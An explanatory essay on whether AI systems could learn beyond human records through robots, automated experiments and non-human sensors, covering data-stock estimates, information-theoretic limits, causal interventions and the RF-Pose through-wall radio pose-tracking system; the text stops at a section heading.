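# Whether AI systems could use robots and new sensors to learn beyond what humans observe

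## What limits does human observation place on what AI systems learn?

Most AI systems in wide use learn from text, images, video and measurements that people chose to record. This large supply of data has been enough to produce systems that write software and hold conversations, but it omits most of what happens in the world because nobody decided to record it. Robots, automated laboratories and sensors unlike human senses can gather data on things that no person observed. It is an open question whether AI systems could learn much from this data that human records do not contain. Answering it requires some idea of how these systems learn and what the records leave out.

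A foundation model is a large model, such as the language models behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. To train a language model, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, short pieces that average about 0.8 English words each. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. After trillions of such steps, the parameters encode grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The size of a training set counts only distinct material. In an example from Our World in Data (2026), a person who learns to identify birds from 100 different photographs has a training set of 100, however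 often they review them.

Text is one modality, or kind of signal. Others include visible light, sound, radio reflections and contact force, and many current models train on several modalities together. Developers have two main ways to train a robot's policy, the learned rule that turns its sensor readings into actions. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations, such as a person guiding a robot arm through folding a towel. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a score for each outcome, and is trained to make high-scoring actions more likely. This trial and error can find actions that no demonstration contains, provided that something can score the outcome.

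### What the records leave out

The recording limit covers what people perceive but do not record. People feel the thread catch when they screw a lid onto a jar, but almost nobody has measured that moment or written it down. A video of the hands helps little because it does not show force.

The reach limit covers what happens where or when no person is present. For example, if milk turns sour in the refrigerator while a family is on holiday, they find it sour when they return, but nobody observed it turning.

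Another limit, the sense limit, covers what human senses do not register. NASA's *Infrared Waves* explains that a television remote control uses infrared light, which is just beyond the visible range. People can therefore watch the channel change without seeing the signal that changed it.

All three limits can apply to a single event, such as a bat calling at a pitch too high for human ears in a cave that nobody has entered. They are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A person could wear a glove with force sensors to record the force on the jar lid. Observing the milk requires a device that stays behind when people leave. Observing infrared requires a different detector and then some way to interpret its readings.

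All three limits concern the data that goes into a model, and its output can go somewhat further than that data. A model may combine two records that no reader ever compared and reach a conclusion found in neither. This helps much less when the records contain almost no information about the quantity being estimated, as with the force on the lid.

### The human senses in figures

The human eye detects only a small part of the electromagnetic spectrum, which runs from very long radio waves to very short gamma rays (NASA, *Tour of the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, 2023). Visible wavelengths extend from about 380 nanometres, at the violet end, to about 700, at the red (National Geographic, *Visible Light*). According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Visible Light* (2025), they make up about 0.0035 percent of the spectrum.

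That percentage conveys the right impression, but no single figure is correct, because the answer depends on where one ends the spectrum and how one measures along it. NASA's poster *The Electromagnetic Spectrum* has a frequency axis that runs from 10⁵ to 10²¹ hertz, with each power of ten taking up equal space. The visible band occupies between one and two percent of that axis's length, but only about 0.00004 percent of the same range measured in plain hertz. On any scale, human vision spans less than one octave, meaning that the highest visible frequency is less than double the lowest.

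Human hearing is broader by that measure, spanning roughly ten octaves in a young ear, from about 20 to 20,000 hertz. A piano covering this range would need about 120 keys instead of 88 (*What Makes Human Hearing Special?*). Cats and dogs hear up to about 40,000 hertz and mice up to about 80,000, though mice hear almost nothing below 1,000 hertz, where the frequencies important for speech lie. Whales signal with infrasound, which is below the human range, and dog whistles produce ultrasound, which is above it (*The Role of Sound in Livestock Farming*).

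A different sort of figure bears on the recording limit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One of their examples is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute. At five characters to a word, this makes 10 keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit to what a reader could already guess, which gives

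10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Other activities have similar rates. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so they take in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. The lowest rate in the survey is about 5, for memorising binary digits, and the highest is 30 to 50, for recognising objects. The senses take in far more information. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory intake to behaviour at about 100 million to one.

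*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that the 10 bits count only information that changes the outcome of a task. For example, they include which key a person presses but not small differences in how hard. The figure is therefore not a limit on how much people see. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's article *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). A robot policy has to get movements like walking right, and it may also need details such as the force of a keystroke, which the calculation treats as noise.

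The estimate is more useful as a measure of how slowly people convey information when they deliberately describe something. Someone putting an experience into words conveys at most a few tens of bits per second and remembers little more to add later. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene they were just looking at. Cameras and microphones avoid this limit and often record things their owners never noticed. But they record only from where someone put them, and mostly capture images and sound, which people like to play back.

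### How much people have put online

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tried to estimate how much human observation has been recorded. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made a first forecast in *Will we run out of data?* and replaced it in June 2024. The figures now in circulation come from that revision, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) summarised under the same title.

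Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on the indexed web by multiplying the number of pages by the average amount of text per page. To estimate the number of pages, they took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and looked up how many results Google reported for each. This gave about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with a 95 percent range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, supplied the average amount of plain text per page, about 7,000 bytes. At about four bytes per token, the middle values give about 440 trillion tokens. Because each input is uncertain, the researchers also ran simulations over the ranges, which gave a median of 510 trillion.

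The conversion for images and video was cruder. One earlier estimate equated an image with at least three tokens of text, while image models often use hundreds of tokens to encode one. The researchers chose a middle value of about 30 tokens per image and used the same value for each second of video.

| Stock (2024 estimate) | Trillions of tokens | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
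| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages outside search engines | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The paper's estimate of video tokens does not follow from its own inputs. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens per second, ten years of uploads comes to about 300 trillion tokens, not the paper's 100 trillion. Scaling up from YouTube's 7 percent share of internet traffic then gives roughly 4,000 trillion tokens for all video, instead of 1,350 trillion. The paper presents these numbers as rough, and the error matters less than it seems to because training sets have grown so fast.

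The forecast also depends on how fast training sets grow. The largest known sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and sizes had been rising about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model, and that training on the same text several times would extend the supply. This left an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Ten trillion growing 2.4-fold a year reaches 300 trillion in just under four years, close to their median forecast of 2028 for full use. Their full model also allows for slower growth in computing power, and gives an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers who train on extra data to get smaller, cheaper models would use up the stock sooner. At this pace, even tripling the stock would delay full use by little more than a year.

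That interval has now begun, and outsiders cannot easily tell how close developers are to the end of the stock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes leading models that train on tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. According to the same report, leading researchers have claimed that good human text is already exhausted, which they call "peak data". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) describes exhaustion of general public text before 2027 as plausible, but projects that other modalities and synthetic data, which models generate themselves, will give developers enough data overall until 2030.

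Synthetic data has done best where a program can check the answer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from machine-made attempts at geometry problems. But checking a claim about how an untested alloy behaves usually takes an experiment. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in the broad first stage of training. Newly published web pages may not relieve the shortage either. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, the content-analytics firm Graphite reported that AI systems had generated over half of new online content since January 2025, and the Stanford report cites this figure with a caveat about method.

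There would still be more to observe if web text ran out, since Epoch's estimate counts only what people have put online. Villalobos and colleagues give two examples of how much more data there could be. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if every one recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times all the video on the web. Astronomy and genomics, at face value, already supply about a million trillion tokens, also roughly a thousand times the estimates for text, images or video. The researchers point out that much of this data is repetition and noise, and they could not say whether it would improve a language model. Most of the cameras, for example, would record little of use because they would be in people's pockets. The volume of data therefore doesn't show how much AI systems could learn from it, and data from robots, which include actions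 as well as sensor readings, are scarce compared with the web.

### Instruments that already pass the sense limit

Telescopes on the ground and in space measure the full range of electromagnetic waves from celestial objects. Sequencing machines read the order of the chemical units in DNA, which humans cannot sense. *Infrared Catch the Wave*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shows lava flows in Hawaii glowing with heat in a night image that the ASTER instrument took from the Terra satellite in June 2000. It also shows ancient roads in Chaco Canyon, New Mexico, that another infrared instrument detected.

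People directed all of this. They decided which wavelengths to detect and where to point the detector, and they turned the readings into pictures visible to the human eye. The results are still human-recorded data, since people chose to make and store the measurements. Passing the sense limit therefore leaves much of the recording limit in place, because a model that later trains on the archive can't learn from whatever the instrument's operators did not think to look for or keep.

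The effects of letting AI systems take over parts of the work are much less clear. A model might interpret the raw signal without first turning it into a picture, choose the next measurement, or run the equipment for weeks with nobody there. Success at one of these would not guarantee success at the others. Villalobos and colleagues think AI models will probably need to learn from sensors and real-world experiments to surpass human knowledge about the real world. They mention this only briefly and give no evidence of their own, but David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, have argued the case at length.

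## Could data gathered by machines teach AI systems what human records cannot?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI systems will come to learn mainly from data they generate by acting in an environment. They think the current period, which they call the era of human data, is close to its limit. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. That data also does not contain new theorems and technologies. A system that imitates people can therefore match many human abilities but is unlikely to go far beyond them.

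Silver and Sutton instead propose an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) with a continuous stream of experience. A chatbot mostly handles short conversations and carries little over from one to the next. An agent that kept learning for years could accept a short-term disadvantage for a much later benefit, as people do when they study a language. It would also act and observe in ways other than exchanging text with a user. For example, Silver and Sutton describe a scientific agent that could monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory to run its own experiments.

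The agent would learn from what its actions caused. At present, a human rater often scores an answer before anyone has tried it, so the system can't discover a good strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton instead want grounded rewards, which are scores that come from the environment. An agent working to reduce global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, rather than predicting its taste from the recipe. The agent would use such experience to build a model of how its actions change the world, and plan with it.

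Silver and Sutton also argue from the history of science. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People replaced each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent without a similar check will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

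Silver and Sutton's evidence is narrower than this argument. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in software that checks them, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go. Both programs went beyond human examples by trial and error, but they worked in closed systems with exact rules, and neither used a sensor. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulation to reality. They believe today's methods can, but this is a forecast. The case for gathering data from the physical world needs a further argument, part of which comes from information theory.

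### A ceiling on what records can reveal

Let W be some fact about the world, R the records, and M the model that developers train on them. The mutual information I(W;R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about W, on average. If everything M contains about W came through R, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;R).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can add up what R and M together reveal about W in either order:

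I(W;R) + I(W;M|R) = I(W;M) + I(W;R|M).

The bar means "given", so I(W;M|R) is the information the model would add for someone who already had the records. It is zero because all the model's information came from those records. The last term can't be negative, so I(W;M) can't exceed I(W;R).

The milk from the previous section is a simple example. A family is away for eight days, and the milk in their refrigerator is equally likely to turn sour on any of them. Identifying the day takes 3 bits of information, because 2³ = 8. At the end of the fourth day, a neighbour checks the milk and notes whether it has turned. The note halves the possibilities, so it carries 1 bit. From this note alone, a model can narrow the date to four days at best, regardless of its size or how long it trains.

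A new source of data S, such as an acidity sensor in the carton, raises the ceiling:

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;R) + I(W;S|R).

If the sensor logs a reading every day, it supplies the missing 2 bits, while a second copy of the neighbour's note would supply none. New data help only to the extent that they add information the records lack, so a robot that filmed another million tidy kitchens might contribute very little.

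Li and colleagues also describe what can happen when a model gets no new information from outside. They trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, had it work out those requirements for itself, and then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. Each round, it accepted fewer of the same answers, until it rejected nearly all of them. The work is unfinished, and they give no figures for this result. The decline resembles Silver and Sutton's echo chamber, although the inequality only rules out a gain in information and does not imply that a model must get worse.

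### Skill without new observations

The ceiling limits a system's information about the world, but its skill can still grow. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so anything that follows from the data counts as already known. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a player who knows the rules has nothing left to learn. Yet AlphaZero started with only the rules and became stronger than any human. By the same measure, a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar axioms gains no information.

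In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that fits these cases better. Epiplexity is the amount of structure, excluding random detail, that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By this measure, a learner can extract more structure from data than there was in the process that produced it. For example, the writer of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues. A model that predicts the name on the last page has to reason from the clues to the culprit, which the writer never had to do.

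An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows both a skill that a language model can learn from data and a limit on what it can learn. They generated strings of 32 random bits, scrambled each with a fixed rule, and trained a model to predict the result with a few of the original bits hidden. The model's progress was consistent with a strategy of considering every possible value for the hidden bits and discarding those that the visible part of the result ruled out, which the program that produced the data did not do. But the model's prediction error settled at exactly the number of hidden bits, because its input did not reveal them. Each additional hidden bit also multiplied the computing needed to reach that level of error.

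Models often outperform the people they learned from, and they can continue to do so wherever the answer follows from data they already have. But a model that reasons far better than the neighbour still can't determine which day the milk turned. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that the same ceiling applies to every method, so the inequality doesn't show which method will find a useful pattern. Current systems may be far below the ceiling on many questions, and better reasoning could help more than better sensors on those questions.

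Results in mathematics from 2026 give an idea of how far AI systems can go by reasoning alone. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from Epoch AI. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 percent, on an earlier version of the problem set. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts by another, unreleased model, which OpenAI released in October. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors.

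If a good share of these results hold up, they show that AI systems can sometimes go beyond what people know without new sensors. But they are little evidence that AI systems can do the same for facts that do not follow from axioms. An earlier OpenAI claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, also relied on the unreleased model. Proving something about these equations requires no measurements, but finding out how closely the water around a particular propeller follows them does.

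Li and colleagues treat a proof checker as an outside signal like any other, without making this distinction. The checker's verdicts follow from axioms and rules of inference. If the training data already contain those, the term I(W;S|R) is zero, and the checker helps only by reducing the computation the model has to do. A thermometer reading, by contrast, usually does not follow from the training data.

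### Telling causes from effects

Records can leave a question open even when they contain a great deal of data about it. Let X be whether a machine vibrates and Y whether its bearing runs hot, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The vibration might heat the bearing, or a hot bearing might make the machine vibrate. In causal model A, X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies it with probability 0.9. In causal model B, Y is the coin toss, and X copies it with probability 0.9. Both give the same frequencies:

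| | Y = 0 (cool) | Y = 1 (hot) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 (still) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 (vibrating) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Someone who watched a million such machines would have no evidence favoring either account. If W is the direction of causation and R is the observations, the mutual information I(W;R) is zero, so no model could learn the direction from those observations.

A causal intervention, which sets a variable by acting on the world instead of watching it vary, can separate the two. Suppose a robot shakes the machine and so sets X to 1. Under A, the bearing runs hot with probability 0.9. Under B, shaking makes no difference to the bearing, which is hot with probability 0.5. Each hot bearing therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each cool one divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. If A is true, the average evidence per trial is

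0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

If the bearing ran hot in nine of ten trials, even odds would become about 40 to 1. The weight of evidence, measured here in bits, can accumulate without limit. But the uncertainty between two equally likely accounts is only 1 bit, and the first trial removes about 0.15 bits of it on average.

This difficulty applies to any two variables with a limited number of values. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, 2016) explains that any table of their frequencies is compatible with X causing Y, with Y causing X, and with a hidden third factor causing both. To choose between these explanations, one can intervene or add assumptions. Chalupka and colleagues assumed, roughly, that the cause and the mechanism are independent and that no distribution is more likely than another.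 In simulations that met these assumptions and had no hidden factor, their method got the direction wrong about 40 percent of the time for variables with two values, but less than 0.1 percent of the time for variables with ten. For the vibrating machine, it gives even odds because the table is symmetrical. They also show that under a different assumption about the distributions, the method could be wrong every time.

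Lange (2025) points out in *Causality in the human niche* that passive data can be enough to infer causal effects when the learner already knows how the variables connect and those connections meet certain conditions. Interventions make the task much simpler because the learner has examples of actions and their outcomes, and only has to predict one from the other. A robot can gather such examples by pushing a block thousands of times. Interventions are harder to arrange when they are unethical or need more control than anyone has, as with most questions about the climate. They also take time. Silver and Sutton note that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

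### Experiments already in the records

However, human records are not purely passive, since they include archives from telescopes and gene sequencers and many reports of experiments. If an engineer had shaken a hundred machines and published the results, a language model could learn the direction of causation from the report. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models acquire a good deal of causal knowledge this way, because scientists write largely about causes and understand what they are describing. In tests that the paper cites, GPT-4 did much better than chance at identifying which of two variables causes the other.

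Records can also teach a system how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent to copy an expert in simulated systems of five linked variables. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then picked the action that would most increase a target variable. The variable D never influenced the variable E in the training examples. The agent then acted in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It found the link through its own interventions and scored close to the best possible result, although it had never acted during training. Further tests showed that it could not succeed in a new system by observing alone.

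The argument for machine-gathered data is strongest for experiments that nobody has run or reported, such as tests of an alloy that nobody has made. An AI system could learn experimental method from human records, then run some of these experiments to get the missing results, choosing those it predicts will be most informative.

Having the results does not guarantee that a model will use them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on artificial worlds in which correlation and cause point in opposite directions. Something similar happens when doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients: those who receive it die more often, even if it helps them. Xun raised the share of training examples that involved interventions from none to all, and the models got no better at predicting the direction of an effect. The evidence that each model had before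 it when it answered made more difference:

| Evidence given with the question | Correct direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The counts are out of 50 worlds, and all three models were trained only on intervention questions. When Xun deleted the passive observations from the mixed evidence, without retraining, the model gave the correct direction in seven of the nine worlds scored. The model had therefore learned what it needed to find the direction, but the correlations in the mixed evidence had led it to the wrong answer. The main models had only about 26 million parameters, though wrong directions were also more common with mixed evidence in a version with 930 million. If large models behave the same way, the many correlations in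 human records could outweigh a robot's few test results when a model is given both.

### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the AI company AMI, makes a different argument, from the sheer quantity of sensory data. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he estimated that language models train on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of data along the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes per second:

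16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

On these figures, the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. His estimates had changed by 2026. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in Paris in which he put all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. The new figure implies that the child takes in less than 2 megabytes per second, down from 20.

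Such counts depend heavily on what one counts. The cone cells of a single eye can transmit about 200 megabytes per second by Zheng and Meister's figures, and Epoch AI's estimate of the indexed web comes to roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes of text. One could use these numbers to argue that the child takes in far more data than the web contains, or far less.

Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, raised the more basic objection that language is highly compressed, so a byte of text may carry much more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate account of what people perceive and imagine. He thinks most human knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world, and that people plan physical tasks by picturing the results of their actions. He accepts that video is redundant but considers it full of evidence about how objects behave.

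Finzi and colleagues estimated the epiplexity, or learnable structure, in a trillion tokens each of text, images and video. Text had the most. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat so much. In a smaller test on tiny pictures, over 99 percent of the information was random, such as the exact shade of individual pixels, so the number of raw bytes is a poor measure of how much a model could learn. The estimates also depend on how the data is encoded. An encoding that let the model concentrate on larger shapes raised the estimate for images considerably. LeCun's systems similarly predict an abstract description of a scene instead of every pixel, so they ignore detail that nobody could predict.

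What a model can learn from data also depends on the model. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a middle range in which data are neither too simple nor too hard for a particular learner, given its size and available computing power. For example, a child and a language model could learn very different amounts from watching the same street.

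In training experiments so far, visual data has done little to improve language modeling. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan, LeCun and colleagues trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, with or without a similar amount of visual data. Adding video made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text and slightly worse at predicting a less familiar collection. *More Than Seeing* (2026) also finds that images leave text learning almost unchanged, but that their benefit for tasks combining pictures and words grows with computing power.

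A test on text can hardly detect knowledge that text leaves out, though. Tong and colleagues also tested whether their models could predict the view after a given movement. Most of that ability came from general training on data such as video, and the models needed little navigation data. They also found that vision needs considerably more data than language, which fits Finzi and colleagues' estimates that visual data has a low density of learnable structure.

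*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) tests something close to LeCun's comparison, using egocentric video from cameras that children wore. Its models learned to match words with what the child was seeing. They improved much faster with more data when the part that processes images had been trained on internet data than when it had been trained on the children's own video. Children do learn words from views like these, so the models either extract less from the video or lack something else that the child has. For example, the models have no control over what happens in the video. A child who wonders whether a cup is full can lift it, but a model trained on the recording can learn only from the times when the child happened to lift one.

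## What can AI systems learn from signals that human senses do not register?

A model that receives radio echoes or readings from a gravity satellite starts with no sense of what they mean, and people can't explain the readings by looking at them. Developers therefore have to turn the signal into numbers and find a way to train on them without human labels. RF-Pose, a system that tracks people through walls from the radio waves their bodies reflect, illustrates this process. MIT researchers Zhao, Li and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*.

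### From a physical signal to numbers

A sensor first converts a physical signal into an electrical one, a step called transduction. RF-Pose transmits radio waves at a thousandth of the power of WiFi, and its antennas convert the returning waves into small voltages. The transmitted frequency rises steadily, so when an echo arrives, the transmitter is already sending a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies gives the echo's travel time and therefore the distance. Rows of antennas give the direction, because an echo from one side reaches the near end of the row slightly before the far end.

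A radio of this kind can separate two objects at different distances if they are at least c/2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies it sweeps through. RF-Pose can separate objects about 10 centimetres apart, which implies

B = (3 × 10⁸ metres per second) / (2 × 0.1 metres) = 1.5 billion hertz.

It is much less precise about direction. Its angular resolution is 15 degrees, which at a distance of 5 metres covers about 1.3 metres.

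A circuit next samples the signal by measuring the voltage at regular intervals. To capture a given frequency, it has to take more than two samples per cycle. A common standard for digital audio takes 44,100 samples per second, enough for frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, slightly above the limit of human hearing. A bat call at 50,000 hertz is too high for this format, and recorders normally filter it out because it would otherwise appear in the file as a false tone at 5,900 hertz. The format's designers based it on the limits of human hearing, so an ordinary recording contains no useful information about the bat, even if the microphone was next to it.

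Calibration relates the samples to a physical quantity and corrects for the instrument's own effects. For example, a weather satellite looking down at an angle sees through more air than one looking straight down, so its reading depends on the viewing angle as well as the weather. Engineers usually correct for this by hand, but a model can learn some of the correction. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, set the viewing angle to zero in the input to their weather model, GraphDOP. Its predictions changed, which they take as evidence that it had learned the effect of viewing angle.

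The last step converts the calibrated readings into a form that a neural network accepts. RF-Pose's radio produces 30 pairs of heatmaps per second, with one map in each pair showing reflections as viewed from above and the other as viewed from the side. Each point has a strength and a phase (the position of the wave in its cycle), which the network receives as two ordinary numbers. Weather data are harder to arrange because, as *DAWP* (2025) describes, stations, ships and satellites report from irregular places and times. GraphDOP attaches each observation to the nearest point on a global grid with roughly one-degree spacing. An encoder, the part of a network that translates input into internal numbers, then summarises the observations around each point.

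### Training without human labels

One way to learn from these signals is to hide part of the signal and train the model to predict it, much as language models predict the next token. GraphDOP takes in 12 hours of observations and is trained to predict what the same kinds of instruments will measure over the next 12 hours, with as little average squared error as possible. This method needs no labels, but it does not show what the model's internal numbers represent.

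Another route is to align the new modality with one that people understand better. Suppose that a radio and a camera record the same room. One encoder turns each radio clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and another encoder does the same for each video clip. Training then pulls the embeddings of clips from the same moment together and pushes the others apart. The usual contrastive loss for a batch of N pairs is

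L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ].

Here aᵢ is the embedding of radio clip i, and bᵢ is the embedding of the video clip from the same moment. The function s measures their similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. The numerator is the score of the true pair, and the denominator is the sum of the scores of radio clip i with every video clip in the batch, so the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the matching video clip. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. Many systems also compute the loss in the other direction, from video to radio, and average the two.

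For example, take four pairs in which each radio clip has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 to the other three video clips. With τ = 0.1, the probability of the right partner is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 3e²) ≈ 0.993,

and the loss is about 0.007. With τ = 1, the same similarities would give a probability of only 0.38. A model that could not tell the clips apart would give each a probability of 0.25, for a loss of about 1.39.

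Training with this loss alone does little to make a model keep information from the radio that the camera lacks. On average, the loss cannot fall below log N minus the mutual information between the two signals, so training improves the model only by capturing what the signals share. A heartbeat under a thick coat might show in the radio echo, but it would not help match the echo with a video in which the heartbeat is invisible.

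A third approach, cross-modal supervision, borrows labels from another sensor. RF-Pose's developers attached a web camera to the radio and used OpenPose, an existing program that locates people's joints in images, as a teacher. For every video frame, OpenPose produced a set of maps showing how likely each pixel was to contain a particular body part. The radio network, or student, learned to produce the same maps from the heatmaps alone. It covered 14 points on the body, including the head, elbows and knees. The loss for each pixel of each map is

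−[T log S + (1 − T) log(1 − S)],

where T is the teacher's value and S is the student's. If the teacher gives a pixel 0.9, the loss is 0.33 when the student also gives 0.9, but 2.08 when the student gives 0.1. (The paper prints T and S the other way round, apparently by mistake, since that version would push all the student's values to 0 or 1.)

### Tracking people through a wall

Zhao and colleagues collected more than 50 hours of paired radio and video in 50 places around their campus, including offices, cafeterias and corridors. They trained RF-Pose on 70 percent of the scenes where the camera could see the people, and tested it in different places. For the tests through walls, they set up eight more cameras on the far side to record where people actually were, and used none of that footage for training.

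The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a system finds more of the people present and lower when it makes false detections. A loose match allows larger errors in joint positions than a strict one, and the overall score is the average across ten levels of strictness.

| Test | RF-Pose, from radio | OpenPose, from video |
|---|---|---|
| People in view, overall | 62.4 | 68.8 |
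| People in view, loose match | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| People in view, strict match | 70.7 | 72.6 |
| People behind a wall, overall | 58.1 | fails |
| People behind a wall, loose match | 85.0 | fails |
| People behind a wall, strict match | 66.1 | fails |

The student network scored only about four points lower overall through a wall, although it had never trained on such a scene. A wall weakens radio echoes but largely preserves their pattern. The network also responds to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, so a person behind the wall resembles a fainter version of a person in front of it.

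RF-Pose also scored higher than its teacher, OpenPose, when predicted poses only had to match the true ones loosely. OpenpPose sometimes detected a person in a poster or a window reflection, where there was no body to reflect the radio signal. These labeling errors matched no pattern in the radio signal, so RF-Pose was unlikely to learn them. OpenPose located joints more precisely, especially wrists and ankles, which reflect less of the signal than the torso.

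The radio waves are about 5 centimetres long, and at that wavelength the body acts like a mirror. A forearm at the wrong angle reflects the waves away from the antennas and disappears from the heatmap. The network makes up for this by using several seconds of movement. Its overall score was 62.4 with 100 frames of input, but 30.8 with 6 frames, which cover a fifth of a second. It still failed when a metal cabinet blocked the waves or when people stood close together, and it worked only within about 12 metres.

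A second network identified people from how their radio skeletons moved. It was trained on eight minutes of data from each of 100 people walking. It identified the right person through a wall 84 percent of the time from a two-second clip. The test covered only walking and included only people from the training data.

RF-Pose can thus locate body parts in places where neither a person nor a camera can see. But the camera's labels also limit its output. Earlier radio systems that Zhao and colleagues cite measured breathing and heartbeats from the movement of the chest, while RF-Pose measures neither because its labels covered only the positions of body parts. To learn more than such labels can provide, a model has to train on the signal itself, and developers have taken this approach furthest in weather forecasting.

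### Forecasting from raw observations

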